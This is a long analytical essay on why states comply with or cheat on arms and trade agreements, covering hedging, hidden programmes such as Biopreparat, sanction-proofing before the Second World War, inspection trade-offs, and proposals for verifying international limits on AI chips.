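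The experiment is more relevant to a race for decisive advantage than to Fearon's claim about holding out for better terms, which it does not test. In such a race, the state falling behind may prefer to act while it still can rather than accept any agreement.

### Management or enforcement

Some scholars doubt that punishment has much to do with why states keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that most breaches are not calculated cheating. Treaties are often ambiguous. Some governments lack the money, staff or control over their own territory to do what they promised, and others run into economic or social changes they could not prevent. Such a state needs a clearer rule, technical help or more time, and punishing it would be unfair and probably useless.

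Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply by default. Officials have no time to keep reassessing whether each treaty serves their state's interests, and bureaucracies are built to follow rules, so it is hard to persuade them to violate a treaty outright. States also help write the treaties they sign, so the terms already reflect some of their interests. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and governments seldom use them.

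They acknowledge that much of this is an assumption. There is no sensible way to count how often states comply in general. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it also respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia every day, and it is unclear how much that should count as compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has played little part in it. They dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose ones they can keep without much effort. They compare this to a school orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its performance doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

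Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They model two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. If each country can punish the other only by restoring its own tariffs, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. At a discount factor of 0.95, even endless punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. A deeper cut would need faster detection or a penalty from outside the treaty.

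Some arms control agreements needed little threat of punishment because they required each side to do only what it was already planning to do. The first superpower agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, limited launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%.

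In trade, by contrast, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement, as Downs and colleagues expect. Under the earlier world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it. This does not prove that governments would have refused the cuts without the new procedure.

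The treaties that ended the Cold War are harder to explain for Downs and colleagues, who argue that deep agreements need punishment to hold. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and START cut the long-range warheads counted under its rules by about 40%, both without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the political system that had built the missiles no longer existed. That is a reasonable answer for START, signed in the Soviet Union's last months, but a weaker one for the earlier treaty, signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union still existed under a reforming leader. Deep agreements are therefore possible without punishment, at least when one side's goals have changed.

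Fearon agrees that successful treaties are a biased sample, since states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate it seriously. But he objects that if weak enforcement were all that stopped states from making deep and valuable agreements, their leaders should be unhappy about it and looking for ways to strengthen enforcement. Downs and colleagues do not show that American and Soviet leaders felt this way. Fearon argues that the bigger obstacle in the 1950s was that Washington was waiting for better terms.

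Governments do cheat deliberately on arms agreements. Downs and colleagues describe violations by several members of the Washington Naval Treaty, one of the most ambitious such agreements, which took effect in 1923. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by a fifth. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, such as what counted as a naval base, but misreading the rules does not explain thousands of extra tons on a warship. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding firmly to those it knew about or suspected.

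A ban on a technology that could bring decisive advantage would be about as deep as a treaty can get, and the breach that matters most would be deliberate. The management approach has little to offer against a government that has decided to cheat. Chayes and Chayes themselves say that the acceptable level of compliance depends on what the treaty is meant to protect, and this treaty, unlike most, might not survive a first violation. Their approach is still useful for the many smaller problems a ban would produce, such as a late declaration or a laboratory that exceeds a limit without its government's knowledge. If the only available response is a total economic cutoff, other states will hesitate to use it for these smaller problems, and a government that means to cheat can make its first steps look like one of them.

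## How do states prepare to break an agreement or outlast the punishment?

A government that intends to keep an arms agreement still has reason to prepare for its collapse. If a rival cheats, a state with laboratories and trained staff might catch up in months, while a state without them could spend years as the unarmed side, the position worth 0 in the earlier table. But a government that plans to cheat needs the same laboratories and staff, so rivals cannot easily tell whether a government that has them intends to comply.

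In February 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, said that his country still adhered to the international ban on gas and germ warfare, but that if its enemies used such weapons, "we are prepared—fully prepared—to use them also". Such preparation was legal, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using these weapons but not possessing them. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Kremlin still thought the remark a gross indiscretion, because it wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

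Even disarming in public may not remove suspicion. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and began turning its germ-warfare laboratories over to cancer research. A Soviet delegation toured them in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one.

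A state can prepare by hedging, hiding a programme, working around a treaty's wording, finding a protector, or making itself harder to sanction. Many states have combined several of these.

### Hedging

A state hedges when it stays within a treaty but shortens its breakout time. The best-known form is nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons, but it lets them, under inspection, enrich uranium and separate plutonium for power stations. Both processes can also produce material for a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) think latency may spread, partly because the non-proliferation rules permit the technology.

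Japan has hedged for decades by keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon. Satoshi Morimoto, its defence minister in 2012, described the country's civilian nuclear industry as a "latent deterrent" (Shaw, 2022, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*). Whenever the region has become more dangerous, Japan's leaders have hinted that they might build a bomb, and the United States has responded by repeating its promise to defend Japan. Japan therefore gets some of the benefit of a nuclear weapon without breaking any rule.

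Hedging makes punishment less effective because it leaves other states less time to act. Sanctions that take a year to organise might stop a state that needs three years to build a bomb, but they would come too late for one that needs three months. In the earlier model, hedging raises q, the chance that a violator gets its weapon before anyone can stop it.

Hedging is poor evidence that a state intends to cheat. At least 29 countries have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, but only 19 tried to build them, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*. A coalition that punished every hedger would therefore have punished about ten states that never tried to build the weapon. Sweden and Switzerland, which faced the Soviet Union without a formal ally, worked towards a bomb until the late 1960s but stopped because neither could reach domestic agreement that it wanted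 one. Civilian reactors alone are an even weaker sign, as the title of *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* suggests.

### Hiding a programme

The Soviet Union hid the largest known violation of an arms treaty. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas, the Soviet government decided to use genetic engineering to develop new biological weapons. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 anyway. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites at its height, and that the defence ministry's own biological weapons facilities employed about 15,000 more. Other estimates for Biopreparat are nearer 30,000 to 40,000.

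Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe the layers of the cover story. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of its work. Some staff learned a second story, that the institute studied defences against germ warfare, which the convention allows. Only a small group officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others probably guessed, and one senior scientist remarked that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But the cover fooled some recruits at first. Vladimir Pasechnik accepted an unlimited budget to build a laboratory for basic research and hired 400 scientists before he realised what it was for, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

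The convention made a biological weapons program easier to hide. Britain's original draft would have banned research on the weapons as well as production, and it provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban and the verification provisions when they negotiated the final text.

Soviet motives were mixed. Zilinskas thinks that leading biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, wanted money for genetics and knew that the promise of a weapon would bring it. Some generals may have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating too. Until mid-1971 American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information suggesting that the United States had kept a secret germ-weapons programme. The University of Maryland slides call this "inconceivably stupid", but note that no available Politburo document mentions it. The end of the American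 programme had also given the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead, and its leaders had good reason to think they could keep their own programme secret.

Soviet officials kept most of their biological weapons program secret for 18 years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow answered repeated American protests by accusing Washington of damaging the Biological Weapons Convention and détente. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the program, defected in 1989 and revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When a Biopreparat official brought the draft reply to the Western complaint of May 1990 to Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true."

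Discovery did not lead to sanctions, although calculations about deterrence usually assume that punishment follows once others detect a violation. Britain and the United States told Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter quietly, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was making many other concessions to them. British and American experts visited the first sites in January 1991, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation. He promised to open the military laboratories, but they stayed closed.

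### Working around the text

A state can also obey the terms of a treaty while defeating its purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited smaller ships. Some navies cheated on tonnage, as described earlier, but much of the evasion was legal. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes how Japan rebuilt its old battleships because the treaties stopped it from building new ones.

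Japan's cruisers are a clearer case of planning for the end of a treaty. The London agreement allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, against 180,000 for the United States, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The agreement also allowed Japan 100,450 tons of light cruisers, with guns of about six inches or less. Japan built four *Mogami*-class ships with fifteen such guns each, so they counted as light. After leaving the treaties, it fitted all four with larger guns and reclassified them as heavy cruisers. The hulls had taken years to build, but changing the guns was much quicker.

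Germany moved forbidden work abroad. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) banned it from making or importing poison gas. In the 1920s German soldiers trained with chemical weapons at Tomka, a Soviet test site near the Volga, where Allied inspectors had no authority. In March 1935 Hitler openly broke the treaty by announcing conscription, which it also forbade. Britain, France and Italy condemned him but imposed no penalty.

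On 29 December 1934, Japan openly gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty on 31 December 1936. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), expressed regret in a press release but said that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". Similarly, according to an American telegram published by the US State Department, Japan's illegal act had been to violate a different treaty, on China. Japan then walked out of the next naval conference and refused to limit the size of its guns.

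Fearon's argument about lopsided deals helps to explain why Japan was the one to leave, since it had the smallest share of the three and the most to gain from ending the limits. The notice period gave the others two years' warning. *The Times* called the decision "universally foreseen", according to *Naval Treaty*, a January 1935 newspaper report in Papers Past. But a withdrawal clause removes the legal grounds for punishing a state that uses it. A coalition that wanted to sanction withdrawal as well as cheating would have to write that into the treaty, and some states would then refuse to sign.

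### Finding a protector

A state may not need to hide a weapons programme if a great power will shield it from punishment until it can build the weapon. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. It considered this more important than stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme, so it tolerated the programme through the 1980s. Washington cut off most of its aid to Pakistan in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb.

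Narang calls this strategy sheltered pursuit. Israel used it in the 1960s with tacit American support, and North Korea later relied on China. Switzer (2024), in a review of *Seeking the Bomb*, stresses that the patrons could have stopped all three programmes and chose not to. The weaker states picked a moment when their patron was distracted or wanted something else from them. One important coalition member with a competing interest can therefore be enough to protect a violator.

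### How the expected response shapes the method

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) sorts states by how they pursue nuclear weapons instead of why they want them. Narang's later book refines the scheme into a series of questions. A state will only hedge if it faces no acute threat, has a great power's formal promise to defend it, or cannot agree at home that it wants a bomb. If a state does decide to build, its strategy depends on whether others can and will stop it. It sprints if they cannot, builds under shelter if they could but a patron will hold them back, and otherwise hides its program.

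| Strategy | Response the state expects | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Others cannot stop it | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six built a bomb |
| Sheltered pursuit | A patron will prevent severe punishment | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three built a bomb |
| Hiding | An attack or crippling sanctions if others find out | Ten states, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa | Only South Africa built a bomb |
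| Hedging | Others will tolerate it if it stops short | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and others | None of these built a bomb |

Only states that others could not stop were able to sprint, so the table does not show that a weak state would do better by sprinting. It does suggest that fear of punishment hinders violators by pushing them to hide, which is slow and usually fails. In 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a reactor in Syria that Narang believes was weeks from completion. But he also says that leaders who hide a programme often expect that, if others discover it, they will lose the programme but keep power. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, ruled until 2024.

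Narang reports that his model predicts over 85% of the historical cases correctly. Switzer regards it as a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. He points out that a formal alliance matters less than whether a state believes its ally will honour it. Shaw adds that Narang studied only states that considered building a bomb, so the theory cannot explain why most states never considered it.

If a state chooses its method of violation based on the response it expects, a heavier threat may lead it to hide the violation better, which would partly offset the threat's deterrent effect. In the earlier example, a sanction of 2.4 points was enough to deter a state with a 5% chance of detection in each period. Suppose the coalition raised the sanction to 9 points, and the state responded by hiding well enough to cut that chance to 2%. Deterring it would then require a sanction of 9.1 points, so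 the 9-point threat would fail. The coalition therefore needs to improve its intelligence whenever it increases the punishment.

### Preparing for sanctions

Sanction-proofing means preparing for sanctions so that they do less harm. A state can stockpile what it imports, develop substitutes, find suppliers outside the coalition, or conquer territory that has what it lacks. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that Germany, Italy and Japan did much of this in the 1930s because they feared blockade, and that this fear helped cause the Second World War.

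The fear came from the First World War. Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* puts the number of Germans and Turks who died of hunger because of the Allied blockade at close to a million, according to a review by the economic historian Mark Harrison (2023). William Arnold-Forster, a British official who helped run the blockade, later wrote that its aim was such destitution that German children, "if born at all, should be born dead" (quoted in Tooze, *Chartbook 80*). The victors concluded that threatening the same treatment would deter future aggressors, and they made sanctions the League of Nations' first response to aggressive war.

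Germany, Italy and Japan wanted to overturn the post-war settlement, so they expected sanctions. As Harrison summarises Mulder's argument, they responded by trying to make at home the war materials they had been importing, planning to seize land that could supply food and fuel, and preparing for short wars that would end before a blockade could wear them down. The threat of sanctions therefore helped to determine when they attacked and whom they attacked first.

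After the League sanctioned Italy in November 1935, officials in Berlin and Tokyo paid more and more attention to what sanctions would do to them, Mulder says in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*. The next year Hitler launched the Four-Year Plan to replace imported oil and rubber with synthetic versions. Carl Burckhardt, a Swiss diplomat who met Hitler on 11 August 1939, reported him saying that he needed Ukraine "so they cannot starve us out like in the last war." Less than two weeks later Germany signed a pact with Stalin that brought it Soviet oil and grain. Hitler told his generals that they need not fear a blockade, and invaded Poland on 1 September.

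### The 1941 oil embargo

Japan prepared less successfully. In 1936 army officers murdered its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had held down military spending. Officials who wanted a self-sufficient economy then took over policy, according to The National Interest's *In War, the Economic Weapon Is No Silver Bullet*. But a skirmish near Beijing in July 1937 grew into a war with China before they had got far with their plan. The war used up imported materials and cut Japan off from some of its suppliers.

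In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. Ending the treaty freed it to restrict exports. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, and by August it had in effect stopped selling Japan oil. Britain and the Dutch government-in-exile, which controlled the oil of the East Indies, joined in. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last perhaps two years.

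The stockpile let Japan survive the embargo for a while, but its leaders had a reason to hurry because every month of negotiation left the navy with less fuel. They were not willing to give up their conquests in China to get the embargo lifted. In December 1941 they attacked Pearl Harbor and British Malaya, and by March 1942 they had taken the Dutch oilfields. This resembles Fearon's 1995 model, in which a state that expects to grow weaker prefers to fight while it still can.

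### How much did fear of blockade matter?

The main difficulty with Mulder's argument is that the three governments had other reasons to expand. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, four years before the sanctions on Italy. Mulder himself says German worries about blockade came before those sanctions, and food supplies were already a major concern in Nazi ideology. Leaders who want an empire for its own sake may also find it useful to claim they need one to survive.

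Mulder's book is also mostly about the people who designed sanctions. It gives one chapter to the "blockade phobia" of the governments that feared them, so it has less evidence about how those governments made decisions. Harrison objects that the book does not separate the effects of the First World War blockade from those of combat, mobilisation and countermeasures against the blockade. Rhode, in his *Book Review*, thinks it overstates how well supplied with food Germany and its allies were during the war. If Rhode is right, German fears of another blockade were more reasonable than Mulder implies, but this would not weaken Mulder's main argument.

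There is good evidence that fear of blockade affected the timing and targets of the war, but much weaker evidence that there would have been no war without that fear. The embargo of 1941 is the best single case, because Japan attacked within months and went straight for the oil. Even then, Japan was already four years into a war of conquest, and the United States could have avoided the confrontation only by continuing to supply fuel for that war.

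Threats of sanctions restrained some states between the wars. Harrison lists Yugoslavia, Turkey, Greece and Spain as examples. None of these countries had much chance of feeding and fuelling itself through a long blockade, or of conquering a neighbour that had the food and fuel it needed. Germany and Japan thought they had such a chance, which made them hard to deter with a threat that would be carried out slowly.

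### What an announced cutoff would do

A coalition that threatens a total economic cutoff has to announce the threat for it to deter anyone, but potential violators then know what to prepare for. In the earlier example, a cutoff that took away 5 points a period deterred a patient state as long as its chance of getting away with a decisive advantage was 50% or less. If the state halves its dependence on the coalition before it cheats, the same cutoff takes away only 2.5 points a period and deters it only if that chance is about 39% or less. The threat would be strongest on the day it was announced and would weaken as the state built up stockpiles and substitute industries.

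States that intend to comply would prepare too, because they could not be sure the coalition would never cut them off for some other reason, and their stockpiles would alarm other states. A coalition could reduce this problem by stating exactly which acts would trigger a cutoff and which would end it, and by guaranteeing supplies to states that pass inspection. Such promises are hard to make believable, particularly if members have used trade restrictions in other disputes.

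Japan's case also suggests that a cutoff needs terms the target could accept. A state with two years of fuel, no prospect of more and no tolerable way to comply has a reason to go to war before the fuel runs out. The danger is smaller if the coalition can stop the forbidden programme before then, or if the target has nothing within reach to conquer. Threats to withhold goods that spoil, wear out or take decades to learn to make would stay effective longest, because states cannot easily stockpile them or make their own.

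## Can violations be detected in time?

The penalty needed to deter a state from cheating rises steeply as the chance of detection falls, so good monitoring can greatly reduce the need for heavy sanctions. Rivals can monitor each other through inspections, but inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how well defended it is and what else it holds. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

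### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A watches state B, which can arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of the disputed good or ends the bargaining with a step that uses up resources, such as an attack or an arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and then whether to try to build a weapon in secret. An attempt lowers B's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors.

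An agreement saves both sides the cost of a conflict. Call that saving S, which is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying. Call G the amount by which B would be better off newly armed than caught and punished. With d as the discount factor, B can be trusted to comply if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying.

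The chance of detection that A needs depends heavily on how quickly B can arm. As an illustration, suppose the things in dispute are worth 10 points in total, a war today would leave A with 6 and B with 3, and a newly armed B could demand 8. Peace then saves 1 point, and arming is worth 5 to B. Let k be 0.2 and d be 0.9. A needs about a 20% chance of noticing each attempt to arm if the attempt has a 10% chance of success, and about a 72% chance if it has a 20% chance of success.

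Inspections can also reveal too much, because what A learns may improve its prospects in a war. In the 10% case, no agreement survives if inspections raise the value of war to A from 6 points to more than about 6.7. A would then demand so much to stay at peace that B would do better to expel the inspectors and arm openly. In the 20% case, the limit is about 6.2. If B could arm faster, A would need to watch it more closely, but B could safely reveal less.

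Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming. Under perfect monitoring, A would discover cheating at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This holds only if signing does not slow A's response. A state that closed its laboratories to comply would start further behind than one that never signed, which is one reason states hedge.

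### Does the record fit?

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact the plotters. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

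Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is more plausible than the second, because a government that was already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied by any inspection.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage would escape notice, as many did. Armies and air forces were harder to judge, because a conscript could return to the ranks in days and an airliner factory could switch to bombers. Britain refused the inspections that limits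 on them would have required. It feared that if inspections revealed how low its stocks of war material were, France would stop believing its promise of help against Germany.

The superpowers found a way to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could see. The missiles' mobile launchers could evade satellites, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial secrets. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The 1987 treaty allowed close inspection but protected the most sensitive sites. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the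 plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The last detail suggests that a state's fear of inspection can change with its politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make an agreement possible, and that states that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

Officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors would be spies, which weakens the evidence. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on internal documents, which are harder to dismiss than speeches, but Soviet documents are scarce.

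### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. The study covers 24 kinds of weapon technology, some of them split into periods, which makes 29 cases.

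| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart | Agreements that need intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970 |

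Satellites moved from the best category for detecting violations to the worst. In the 1960s, military and scientific satellites looked different and did few jobs, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American space shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the superpowers reached agreements on missiles during that period.

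A freeze on long-range missiles proposed in 1964 failed, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because they now sat in hardened silos while space rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

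Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and states will not show that code to rivals who could learn about many other systems from it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done. This approach would be of little use against a superintelligence that its developers could not control or that gave them a decisive advantage.

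Their conclusion is about finished AI systems, but an agreement could limit the hardware used to build the most capable ones. Their data set excludes components such as microprocessors, so it does not directly test that approach. Still, they expect that most of the technologies they excluded would belong in the dead zone, and they know of no agreement that limits any of them.

### A violation found in the air

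The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, apart from small exempted uses. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, give or take 5,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation might have made the true rise up to 50% smaller, but could not explain all of it.

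The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated China's foam industry straight after that report and found widespread illegal use of the gas. It then tested foam from three Chinese companies, and every sample contained CFC-11, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). In May 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, by Rigby and colleagues, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase to eastern China. The region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. China was still disputing the evidence in June.

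Eastern China's emissions nevertheless fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below their level before the violation. The Chinese government and industry had acted after the reports, and the ozone layer seems to have avoided any substantial delay in its recovery. Publicity may not fully explain the drop, because measurements of related chemicals suggest that production began to fall in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the first report. Up to 112,000 extra tonnes may remain in the region's foam and other products, from which the gas will leak for years.

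The CFC-11 case is about as favourable as detection gets. The gas spreads around the world, so scientists could measure it without getting China's permission or learning military secrets. Even so, they took about five years to discover the rise in emissions and another year to identify where it came from. That delay was acceptable for protecting the ozone layer, but it would probably be too long for a coalition trying to stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage. A secret AI project also releases no gas that scientists could measure from abroad.

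### The inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has one of the strongest inspection clauses in any arms treaty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The accused state cannot veto it, but can shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

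No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even when it suspected another member of a violation. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury. It invited the convention's inspectors to analyse samples in England but did not ask them to search for the source in Russia.

A government has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. Four and a half days may be long enough to clean a laboratory, and if inspectors then found nothing, the suspect would seem innocent. Naming the right building could expose the spy or intercepted message that identified it. The accused could demand an inspection in return, which would worry chemical companies as well as armies. Vaynman and Volpe note that industry pressed for limits on the convention's inspections to protect trade secrets. Because nobody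 has used the clause, the first request would also be a much graver accusation than the clause's drafters probably intended.

The clause may still deter some cheating, since a potential violator cannot be sure that nobody will ever use it. But inspections that require one government to accuse another may do little to raise the chance of detection. Routine inspections and inspections of randomly chosen sites require no accusation. The convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites, but a secret weapons plant would not be among them.

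### Counting AI chips

Hardware is the most promising thing to monitor in AI. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors have a narrow supply chain to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

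If governments let inspectors into data centres, the inspectors could immediately start counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. Chips could later report their location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers around the world. This would replace some inspections, but each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

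A count of chips can miss those that states stockpiled before monitoring began or have smuggled since. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Satellite images can supplement the count, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes them as less robust.

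### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip count shows how much computing a state could do, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are used for. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, say inspectors must confirm both that declared work is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing undeclared work. One approach is to account for every chip-hour. A data centre logs what its chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. They also use power meters and other sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the activity. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

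Other methods restrict what chips can do. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but limit their connection to everything outside. A group could still run a finished model, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's activity with what its owner had declared, and a surrounding enclosure could disable the chip if anyone tampered with it.

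The following estimates of readiness come from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Immediate, given access | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation needed | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Limits on data connections | Minor changes to existing technology | Requires physical access and continued monitoring |
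| FlexHEG processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Tampering by a well-funded state |
| Repeating declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Such facilities are hard to agree on and build |
| Security features built into chips | Unsolved technical problems | States may distrust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |

Both reports are overviews of mostly untested ideas. Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and describe their paper as early work that has not been formally peer reviewed. They propose six layers of verification and think each could catch violations independently, but they expect states to be able to evade the layers that depend on hardware until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods need years of development.

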